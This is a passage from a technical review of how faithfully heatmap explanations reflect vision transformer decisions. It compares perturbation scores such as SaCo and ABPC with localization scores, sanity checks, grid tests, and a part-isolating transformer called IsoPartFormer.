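Wu and colleagues argue that SaCo measures something the older scores miss. They ranked individual images by each score and found rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.22 between SaCo and the older scores, compared with an average of 0.48 among the older scores. But they didn't compare SaCo with ABPC. The table lists their ImageNet results, averaged over the three transformers, alongside Leem and Seo's ABPC results for the methods both studies tested.

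| Method | SaCo, 5 groups | SaCo, 10 groups | SaCo, 20 groups | ABPC, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-based method with plain attention weights | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 | – |
| LRP-based method | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 | 0.340 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 | 0.270 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.269 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 | – |
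| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.069 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 | – |
| Full LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

SaCo and ABPC rank the six methods that have both scores in the same order, whatever the number of groups. Full LRP is close to 0 on both. The two tests remove pixels so differently that they could easily have disagreed, so their agreement makes this ranking more credible. It also suggests that SaCo differs less from ABPC than from the one-directional scores.

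The number of groups matters for the other methods. With 5 groups, the LRP-based method scores 0.57, far ahead of ATTCAT at 0.32, but with 20 groups it scores 0.29 and falls behind ATTCAT at 0.36. A study that reports SaCo for only one number of groups can therefore give a misleading ranking. Wu and colleagues say the best number depends on the needs of the evaluation but offer no rule for choosing it.

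SaCo still replaces the removed pixels with a mean value. With ten groups, only a tenth of the image is missing at any time, so it should look less unnatural than an image near the end of a removal curve. But Wu and colleagues didn't test whether filling the pixels differently would change their results.

They did use SaCo to examine which parts of a heatmap method help. With ten groups, raw attention from the last layer scored 0.18. Combining all layers raised the score to 0.25, adding class gradients to the last layer alone raised it to 0.38, and doing both raised it to 0.46. The larger gain from gradients fits the breast MRI results, where Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout owed much of their advantage to class information.

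### When either of two patches is enough

Removing groups of patches separately can miss duplicate evidence, such as the two wheels of a car. Cumulative removal partly avoids this problem. Suppose a model's class score stays at 1 if only one of patches A and B is removed but falls to 0 if both are, while patches C and D have no effect.

Removing any one patch changes nothing, so all four drops are 0 and removing patches one at a time fails to identify either A or B. SaCo counts a tie as agreement, so it gives a perfect score of 1 to practically any heatmap, even one with all its heat on C. Exact ties are rare in a real classifier, but SaCo counts tiny differences between drops as much as large ones. If several parts of an object are each enough for the prediction, accidental differences in the third decimal place can decide many of the comparisons.

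Most methods' scores fall as the number of groups rises. One reason may be that removing a smaller group leaves more duplicate evidence in the picture, so each removal has less effect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a similar pairwise rule for single features, in which changing the feature with the larger importance value should change the output more. Duplicate evidence causes the same problem for that rule.

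Cumulative removal does better here, but the curve can still mislead. If a heatmap ranks A first and B second, removing A leaves the score at 1, and then removing B drops it to 0. Someone reading the curve step by step would credit B with the whole drop. If the heatmap ranks B first, the curve is the same, but the reader would credit A. The test can confirm that the two patches matter together, but not how much each contributes. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* traces flaws of this kind to the test's assumption that input features act separately.

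Xie and colleagues call this problem "causal overdetermination", meaning that any of several small parts of an image is enough for the right prediction. Their method, ViT-CX, turns the model's patch tokens into masks, groups similar masks together and measures the class probability when only the area under each mask remains clearly visible. With ViT-B/16, the class probability averaged over the masks was above 0.9 for 20.95 percent of the ImageNet validation images, which means the prediction for those images held under almost any mask.

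The 20.95 percent is a rough measure of duplicate evidence. The masks are soft, so they dim much of the picture without removing it. They were also very similar before grouping, with an average similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical patterns. A high average can therefore mean that most masks kept the same important region, not that different regions would each have been enough.

Filling in the removed area can also create false evidence. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a mask kept the background and blacked out most of a goldfish, yet the model still gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.973. The black area was shaped like a fish. When they added slight noise to the covered area, the probability fell to 0.005. Without this check, a tester might have concluded that the background alone was enough for the prediction.

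### When the two removal orders disagree

MoRF and LeRF can rank heatmaps differently even when the filling does no damage. The model that needs A or B and one that needs both illustrate this. For each model, one heatmap ranks the patches A, B, C, D, and another finds only A and ranks B last. The curves give the class score after removing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 patches.

| Model needs | Heatmap's order | MoRF curve | LeRF curve | ABPC |
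|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A, B, C, D | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.4 |
| A or B | A, C, D, B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| A and B | A, B, C, D | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| A and B | A, C, D, B | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

If either patch is enough, only the MoRF curve shows that the second heatmap missed B, because the LeRF score stays at 1 as long as A remains. If the model needs both patches, only the LeRF curve shows the mistake, because the MoRF score falls to 0 as soon as A is removed. ABPC shows the mistake in both models, but it is 0.4 for the better map in both, so it doesn't show how the patches combine. For the second map, ABPC is 0, the same as the average for random maps, even though that map found A, which is important in both models.

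*Revisiting LRP* shows that the two orders diverge in practice. Its 2025 method also assigns relevance to the vectors that encode each patch's position. The paper compares this method with AttnLRP, an earlier method that leaves these vectors out, on three sizes of DeiT, with heatmaps for both the predicted and the true class. The areas below are percentages.

| Model and class | LeRF, AttnLRP | LeRF, with positions | MoRF, AttnLRP | MoRF, with positions |
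|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, predicted | 52.2 | 55.0 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Base, true | 47.5 | 50.2 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Small, predicted | 50.7 | 53.5 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Small, true | 45.1 | 47.9 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Tiny, predicted | 43.8 | 50.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Tiny, true | 37.5 | 42.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

Adding the positions improved the LeRF area in all six cases, by 2.7 to 6.3 points, but worsened the MoRF area in three, by at most 1.2 points. The difference between the two areas still improved in every case, by 1.5 to 5.5 points, so a study that reported only the difference would show a clear improvement and leave out the worse MoRF results. Su and Luo's BiCAM showed the same pattern against AGCAM on ImageNet.

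This may be because the new maps cover more of the object, whereas AttnLRP concentrates on a few patches. With a broad map, most of the object stays in the image until late in the LeRF test, which helps if the model needs several parts together. But a broad map may not rank the most critical patches highest, and MoRF removes the highest-ranked patches first. *Revisiting LRP* shows the broader coverage in example pictures but doesn't test whether it causes the difference in scores.

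Shanklin and colleagues give a reason not to treat such disagreements simply as measurement error. They sort eight faithfulness scores by what each requires of an explanation. AOPC is among the scores that test whether disturbing the important features changes the output, while insertion is among those that test whether the important features are enough to support it. An explanation can do well on one requirement and badly on the other. In their view, the choice between scores must be justified by how people will use the explanation.

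The MoRF result is relevant to readers who want to know which patches would break a prediction if they were lost, and AttnLRP was slightly better on it in half the cases. LeRF is more relevant to readers who want a part of the picture that is enough to keep the prediction, and the newer method was better on it throughout. ABPC weights both equally, which may suit neither group. Publishing the two areas beside the difference takes little extra work and lets readers use the measure that fits their purpose.

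### Comparing models

Samek and colleagues remark that ABPC reflects the quality of the heatmap method, the classifier's scoring function and the removal process. They introduced it in an appendix to compare removal processes. Using LRP heatmaps for images from the SUN397 dataset, they filled the removed regions with a blur, the average colour at that location, or one of two kinds of random values. Both kinds of random values gave a much larger ABPC than the blur or the average colour, although the heatmap method and the classifier were the same.

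A difference in ABPC can therefore be evidence about one of the three components only if the tester holds the other two fixed. Comparing heatmap methods on one model meets this condition, but comparing models usually doesn't, because a new model changes both the heatmaps and the class scores and may also react differently to the filling.

The best possible score also varies between models. An average ABPC of 0.27 is 90 percent of the maximum on a model where the limit is 0.30, while an average of 0.40 is only 67 percent of the maximum where the limit is 0.60. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) documents this problem for language models and corrects AOPC for the lowest and highest values possible for each model and input. The correction substantially changed the ranking of the models but largely preserved the ranking of the explanation methods.

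Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, show how misleading an uncontrolled comparison of models can be. They trained four classifiers to recognise defect patterns on silicon wafers and gave each a heatmap method suited to its design. They used Attention Rollout for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and Grad-CAM for Swin-Tiny, which restricts attention to local windows, and for two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet121. The table gives deletion areas, so lower is better. RISE, in the second column, estimates importance by running the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image.

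| Model | Own method, zeros | RISE, zeros | Own method, blur | Own method, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
| ResNet18 | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

Judged by the first column alone, the vision transformer looks by far the easiest model to explain. It was also the weakest classifier, which could have made its confidence easier to reduce. But Jia and colleagues got the same ranking on the 140 images that all four models classified correctly. When they removed pixels in random order, the deletion areas were similar for ViT-Tiny (0.480), ResNet18 (0.498) and DenseNet121 (0.508). So ViT-Tiny didn't simply lose confidence faster than the others whichever pixels were missing.

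Grad-CAM was barely better than a random order on ResNet18 and worse than random on DenseNet121. When Jia and colleagues used Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny, the deletion area rose to 0.492, about the same as for a random order. With RISE for every model, the gap nearly disappeared. The first column therefore mainly compares Attention Rollout with Grad-CAM and provides little information about the models themselves.

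RISE's low areas should be read with some caution, because RISE finds important regions by setting pixels to zero, and this test removes pixels the same way. Filling the removed pixels with a blur instead put ResNet18 first and left ViT-Tiny close to last. Jia and colleagues suggest that a small cluster of defects stays visible enough for the classifier after blurring. They regard zero as the more natural replacement because it is the normal background value on wafer maps.

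The ranking changed again on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products with and without defects. ResNet18 came first and ViT-Tiny last. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score describes the combination of model, heatmap method and removal process, not the heatmap method alone. Using the same heatmap method, RISE, for every model didn't settle the comparison on this dataset either. The deletion areas ranged from 0.656 for ViT-Tiny to 0.938 for DenseNet121. Finer masks, which Jia and colleagues tried on 50 images, roughly halved this spread but moved ViT-Tiny from first place to last with one mask size (0.989) and to second-last with the other (0.914). The models may differ in how the evidence they use is spread over the picture, or RISE may work better on some models than on others.

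## Where the two scores disagree and which checks can decide

Leem and Seo gave seven methods both scores on ImageNet, using the same ViT-Base. The table orders them by ABPC.

| Method | IoU | Precision | Recall | Pixel accuracy | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGCAM | 0.521 | 0.830 | 0.628 | 0.734 | 0.369 |
| LRP-based method | 0.203 | 0.911 | 0.218 | 0.586 | 0.340 |
| Partial LRP | 0.230 | 0.830 | 0.254 | 0.596 | 0.270 |
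| Attention Rollout | 0.360 | 0.733 | 0.466 | 0.621 | 0.269 |
| Raw attention | 0.089 | 0.477 | 0.108 | 0.508 | 0.190 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.065 | 0.604 | 0.071 | 0.514 | 0.069 |
| Full LRP | 0.256 | 0.489 | 0.512 | 0.499 | 0.015 |

AGCAM has the highest IoU and ABPC, but the other methods rank differently on the two scores. Full LRP has the third-highest IoU but the lowest ABPC, while the LRP-based method has the second-highest ABPC but only the fifth-highest IoU.

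Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Neither Leem and Seo nor Chefer and colleagues report this correlation, so the values below are new calculations from their published results. These are the ranks of the six methods that both papers tested:

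| Method | IoU, 2024 | ABPC, 2024 | Mean IoU, 2021 | LeRF minus MoRF, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-based method | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial LRP | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Attention Rollout | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Raw attention | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Full LRP | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

For 2024, the squared rank differences add up to 32, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 192/210 = 0.09. Including AGCAM raises ρ to 0.43. For 2021, only two methods swap places, and ρ is 0.94.

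With only six methods, one method can change the correlation a lot. Leaving out full LRP would raise the 2024 correlation from 0.09 to 0.60. The 2021 agreement is harder to attribute to chance, since only 6 of the 720 possible orderings of six methods come that close to a given ranking.

The two papers also compute raw attention differently. Chefer and colleagues took it from the last layer, whereas Leem and Seo summed it over all layers. Without raw attention, the correlations are −0.20 for the 2024 paper and 0.90 for the 2021 paper, so this difference doesn't explain the contrast.

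The two papers' perturbation rankings correlate with each other at 0.94, but their localization rankings correlate at only 0.09. Most of the change therefore comes from how the papers scored localization, since they used different thresholds, annotations and images.

Leem and Seo's other localization scores suggest that the threshold matters most:

| Score compared with ABPC, 2024 | Six methods | With AGCAM |
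|---|---|---|
| Recall | −0.09 | 0.32 |
| IoU | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Pixel accuracy | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Recall depends heavily on how much of a map exceeds the 0.5 threshold, and IoU ranks these methods in nearly the same order as recall. Precision depends more on whether the map's highest values lie on the object, and it agrees fairly well with ABPC. In the 2021 results, average precision, which needs no threshold, ranks the six methods in the same order as the perturbation test.

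### The same conflict within one method

BiCAM shows how far the two scores can diverge when only a method's settings change. Su and Luo varied the number of layers and the temperature T on Pascal VOC. They call their perturbation score "faithfulness" and calculate it the same way as ABPC.

| Layers used | T | IoU | Recall | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 8 (chosen setting) | 2 | 0.370 | 0.586 | 0.463 |
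| All 12 | 2 | 0.284 | 0.395 | 0.475 |
| Last 4 | 2 | 0.209 | 0.265 | 0.457 |
| Last layer only | 2 | 0.149 | 0.182 | 0.350 |
| Last 8 | 3 | 0.206 | 0.259 | 0.490 |
| Last 8 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.114 | 0.447 |

The setting with the best IoU ranks only third by ABPC. Raising T from 2 to 3 gives the best ABPC but lowers IoU from 0.370 to 0.206. Su and Luo chose T = 2 and describe the maps at T = 3 as too smooth. Too much smoothing would normally enlarge the marked region, but at T = 3 the region is only about 40 percent as large as at T = 2 and has higher precision (0.679 against 0.610). The cut at 0.5 may again be responsible.

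Apart from the setting that uses only the last layer, ABPC stays between 0.447 and 0.490 while IoU varies by a factor of 3.5. Tuning BiCAM for IoU therefore mostly changes how much of the object passes the threshold and hardly affects how well the map ranks the patches.

By contrast, the two scores fell together across Chefer and colleagues' variants of the LRP-based method. The full method had a mean IoU of 0.620, with each map thresholded at its mean, and a perturbation gap of 0.371. Leaving out the gradients lowered these to 0.599 and 0.347, and using only the last layer gave 0.599 and 0.344. Using only a single layer near the input gave 0.391 and 0.101.

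### Ten methods on larger transformers

More recent results also show good agreement between the two scores when the localization score doesn't use a threshold. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods on four large vision transformers. To measure a patch's importance, the paper's own method, CAAP, runs the model on a blank image but substitutes the internal activations that the patch and its neighbours had in the real image. The resulting class score is the patch's importance. CAAP makes this substitution in the first two thirds of the layers, because later layers mix in more of the background.

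Izadi and colleagues measured both insertion minus deletion and the area under the precision–recall curve for object pixels, which is close to average precision. The rank correlations between the two scores, calculated from their results, are as follows.

| Model | Rank correlation, ten methods |
|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 0.99 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.88 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 0.84 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 0.78 |

The agreement doesn't prove that either score measures faithfulness. These classifiers may rely on the labelled objects, in which case a faithful map would do well on both tests. But a compact map can also score higher on both for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, because it covers the object neatly and leaves fewer scattered holes when a tester removes pixels.

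The two scores sometimes rank the same method differently. On DeiT3, the gradient method Libra IxG+ came first on the perturbation score, insertion minus deletion (35.8, against 33.3 for CAAP), but sixth on localization (56.5, against 71.2 for CAAP). On DINOv2, MDA ranked third on the perturbation score and sixth on localization. Its perturbation score there is weak evidence of faithfulness, because MDA adjusts its maps directly to do well on insertion and deletion. Even so, it ranked only eighth on that score on ViT-L/16.

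Izadi and colleagues' results also contradict the older ranking of Grad-CAM. In their tests, Grad-CAM beat the LRP-based method on both scores for all four models, although it had been far behind in the 2021 and 2024 results. They used different models from the earlier studies, and probably a different adaptation of Grad-CAM.

### What a disagreement can mean

When a heatmap does well on one test and badly on the other, there are at least four possible explanations:

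- **The model uses part of the object.** A faithful map then has high precision, low recall and a good ABPC. To check this, a tester can keep only the marked part and see whether the class score survives, then keep only the rest of the object. The first result shows whether the part is enough, and the second whether other parts would also be enough.
- **The model uses the surroundings.** A faithful map then has low precision but a good ABPC. Removing tokens outside the object should lower the class score, whatever the heatmap shows.
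- **The map is wrong.** It may cover the object because objects are conspicuous, not because the model used them. ABPC should then be poor, but a poor ABPC alone can also come from the filling.
- **One of the scores is distorted.** Changing the threshold, the filling or the annotation should then change the ranking, although the model and the maps stay the same.

The LRP-based method's results in 2024 fit the first explanation, since its precision was 0.91 and its recall 0.22. They also fit the fourth, because the method's mean IoU was the highest of the six methods when Chefer and colleagues cut each map at its mean. The two explanations are compatible, since the model may use mainly the bird's head while a cut at 0.5 removes the weaker heat on the body.

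Full LRP is easier to judge, since both its precision and its ABPC are close to what random pixels would give. Its maps also seem to hardly depend on the class. In Chefer and colleagues' results, switching from the predicted to the true class left its LeRF area at 43.49 percent, while the area for the LRP-based method rose by 0.9 points. Even a class-specific method can change only a little here, because the predicted and true classes are the same whenever the model is right.

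It is often harder to tell whether the heatmap is wrong or the model is using context. This problem arose in the 2026 study of model scale, where classifiers detected collapsed lungs accurately but their heatmaps missed the annotated region. Checks that don't rely on either score can help.

### Randomizing the trained weights

A heatmap can't explain what a model has learned if it looks the same after the model's learned weights are replaced. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, turned this idea into a test. In the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is (w₁, w₂), so it changes when the weights are replaced. An edge detector applied to a photograph would draw the same outlines whatever the model's weights were, but those outlines could still look like a convincing explanation.

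Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or in one layer at a time with the others left intact. They then compared the new heatmap with the original, using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity. A related test trains a second model on the same images with shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the tests showed that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two methods for convolutional networks, don't depend on the model's parameters or its training data.

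*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tested HiT, a vision transformer designed so that its maps show each patch's contribution to the class score. The test randomized HiT's layers one after another, starting with the deepest. The resulting maps had a low rank correlation with the original maps but a higher ordinary (Pearson) correlation, so how much a map appears to change depends partly on the measure.

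The result of a randomization test also depends on which layers the tester randomizes. Attention Rollout doesn't use the linear classifier after the last layer, so randomizing only that classifier would make the class scores meaningless but leave the rollout map unchanged. Randomizing the attention layers would change the map. A report that a method "passes" therefore needs to specify which weights the tester replaced.

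In *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers*, Stassin, Corduant and colleagues (2023) applied two such checks to ViT-Base on 2,000 ImageNet images. One compared each method's map with its map for an untrained model, and the other compared its maps for two different classes. The checks ranked the methods differently, which is unsurprising because a map can depend on the weights without depending on the class. Attention Rollout, for example, ignores the class by design, so its maps for any two classes have a correlation of 1. Stassin and colleagues found little agreement even among scores meant to measure the same property, and argued against averaging them.

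Passing the randomization test is only a minimum requirement. A method that draws new random values each time it runs would score almost perfectly on both of Stassin and colleagues' checks, because its maps never correlate with one another.

A correct map can also fail the test. Suppose a photograph shows one bird against a plain sky. An untrained network may react most strongly to the only edges in the picture, which belong to the bird, while a trained network uses the bird to identify the species. The two maps would be similar even if the trained network's map were correct. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results depend on the images in this way.

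In that study, researchers built pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight the digit for the first model and the shape for the second. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test, and the researchers saw no reason in the results to prefer either. Randomization can expose a map that ignores the model, but only if the pictures contain something else the map could highlight.

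### Grids and disconnected classifiers

Another approach is to decide in advance where the evidence can be. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, placed several images of different classes in a grid and computed a heatmap for one class. The score is the share of positive heat in that class's cell. In a 2 × 2 grid, a uniform map scores 25 percent.

With an ordinary classifier, a low localization score can still mean either that the heatmap is wrong or that the model used other cells. Rao et al. therefore also tested disconnected classifiers, in which each class score depends on only one cell, so any heat outside that cell is an error in the heatmap method.

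For example, suppose a feature map has four cells, each with the value 1, and the class score depends only on the first cell. The gradient is 1 in the first cell and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, which gives 0.25, and multiplies every cell by that average. Its map is therefore 0.25 everywhere, and three quarters of the heat falls on cells that don't affect the score. A method that multiplies feature and gradient position by position gives 1 in the first cell and 0 in the others.

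Rao et al. used convolutional networks, and their design doesn't transfer easily to a vision transformer. Self-attention connects every patch with every other, so the grid alone doesn't determine which cell the evidence comes from. Blocking attention between cells and giving each cell its own [CLS] token could solve this, but the test would then be too easy for most attention-based methods. Every attention matrix would be zero between cells, and so would their product, so even Attention Rollout would place all its attribution in the correct cell.

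Grids also look unlike ordinary photographs. In a 2 × 2 grid of 224 × 224 pixels, each image shrinks to 49 patches, and a classifier trained on single pictures may respond to the grid unusually. The score also counts all the heat in a cell equally, so it doesn't measure whether the heat lies on the part of the object that mattered.

### Birds with removable parts

FunnyBirds (2023), by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, is a dataset of computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed. A tester can remove the beak and redraw the same bird without leaving a grey square or smeared background. According to Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) in *Keeping Parts Honest*, this lets testers check the importance of parts against a ground truth.

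Suppose that removing a bird's beak, wings, tail, feet and eyes, one at a time, lowers the class score by 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, respectively. A heatmap that puts 3, 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 units of heat on those parts ranks them in the same order except that it swaps the beak and the wings, so its rank correlation with the score drops is 0.9. Because the drops measure the model's own response, covering the whole bird does not raise a heatmap's score if the model used only the beak.

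The reference also has limits. When a beak and a tail are each enough to identify the bird, both still look unimportant. A picture of a bird with no beak may also be unlike the training images, unless those included incomplete birds. And a classifier of artificial birds may rely on simpler cues than a classifier of photographs, so a method may rank differently on the two.

### A transformer that keeps parts separate

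Tomczyk and colleagues instead restricted the architecture. They began with existing classifiers that attribute each decision to regions of the image, such as a wing. In a normal transformer, the tokens on the wing also contain information from the rest of the image. To measure how much these classifiers depend on that outside information, they encoded each region with all other patch tokens removed. The table shows accuracy on CUB-200 in percent.

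| Classifier | Normal attention | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues' classifier | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

Encoding the whole picture as one region reproduced the normal accuracy for three of the classifiers and came close for the other two, so removing tokens does not in itself cause the losses. A classifier may also fail on fragments because it wasn't trained on any. PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy after retraining, so unfamiliar inputs probably explain much of its loss. Tomczyk and colleagues warn against reading the loss as the share of a decision that comes from elsewhere in the picture.

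In a larger version of Zhu and colleagues' classifier, the patches it assigned to the background were enough on their own to identify the species of bird in 90.0 percent of 300 images, while the patches it assigned to the foreground were enough in only 9.3 percent. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the larger model keeps its evidence in background tokens. But the isolated background tokens couldn't receive any information from the foreground, and scenery alone is unlikely to identify one of 200 species so often. The classifier may have assigned much of the bird to the background, in which case the test didn't separate the bird from the scenery.

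Their own model, IsoPartFormer, works as follows.

1. Software separates the object from its background, and the model divides the object into up to six parts without using part labels.
2. Each part passes through the transformer alone.
3. Each pair of parts then passes through the last few layers together, with no other parts present. Six parts make 15 pairs.
4. The model compares every part and pair with learned examples of each class and adds up the results to get the class score.

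The part and pair terms add up exactly to the class score, and each term depends only on the patches it is credited to. With ViT-Base, accuracy on CUB-200 was 90.7 percent, compared with 92.2 percent for the same design with normal attention.

That second version is a useful control because it has the same parts and also adds up its terms exactly. The comparison below uses the largest model and CUB-200.

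| Test | Isolated parts | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still credited to a part after mean colour replaces its pixels | 5.9% | 86.0% |
| Rank correlation between a part's claimed contribution and the effect of removing its pixels | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Swapped part favours the new bird's class | 64.7% | 11.3% |
| Swapped part still favours the original class | 3.1% | 86.3% |
| Original explanation, with the swapped term exchanged, predicts the new decision | 100% | 84.4% |

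In the part-removal test, the isolated model's explanation predicted quite well which parts mattered most. Removing tokens instead of pixels raised the rank correlation to 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the existing classifiers. In the control, a part's term could stay almost unchanged after the part was removed, because attention had brought in information from the rest of the bird. An explanation whose terms add up exactly is therefore not necessarily faithful to regions of the picture.

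The part-swap test replaces one part's tokens with those of the same part from a bird of the runner-up class. It can detect evidence that removal misses. Removing one part changed the isolated model's prediction in 2 percent of cases, since the other parts were usually enough to preserve it. Swapping one part changed the prediction to the other bird's class in 14 percent of cases. The 100 percent in the last row follows from the design, because a swap can't alter any term that doesn't contain the swapped part.

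Tomczyk and colleagues also replaced the learned class examples with random ones. The rank correlation between the old and new explanations fell to zero, and accuracy fell from 92.0 to 1.5 percent. In another check, they painted every part in the mean colour but kept the parts' shapes and positions. The part terms alone then identified 0.7 percent of the birds, close to the 0.5 percent expected by chance. The control still identified 37.5 percent, so in the control, shape and layout contained considerable information about the class.

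The isolated model also provides a rare test of the perturbation score itself. On 200 bird pictures, Tomczyk and colleagues measured pixel deletion and insertion for nine explanation methods, many of them specific to their own models. Subtracting deletion from insertion gives 0.78 for SOP, 0.71 for Grad-CAM, 0.70 for PDiscoFormer and 0.69 for IsoPartFormer. B-cos ViT, a transformer whose class score is an exact sum over pixels, scores only 0.22. Because the models differ, these figures can't be used to rank the explanations. IsoPartFormer also spreads each part's value evenly over its pixels, so the order of pixels within a part is arbitrary. Still, an explanation can account exactly for a class score and have an unremarkable perturbation score.

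A model of this kind could be used to test ordinary heatmap methods. An evaluator could run AGCAM or the LRP-based method on it, add up the heatmap values on each part, and compare the totals with the known contributions. This would show whether a method can recover the contributions of isolated parts, but a method that passes might still fail when attention mixes information from the whole image.

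The guarantee applies only once the parts are fixed, and the software that crops the picture and finds the parts still processes the whole image. When Tomczyk and colleagues reran this software after each removal, the rank correlation between claimed and measured effects fell from 0.93 to 0.62, partly because the crop moved in 42 percent of the edits. Putting the bird in front of a different background changed the prediction in 21.5 percent of the images, but in none when the original crop and parts were kept. The explanation of the isolated classifier can therefore be correct even though the complete system depends on the background.
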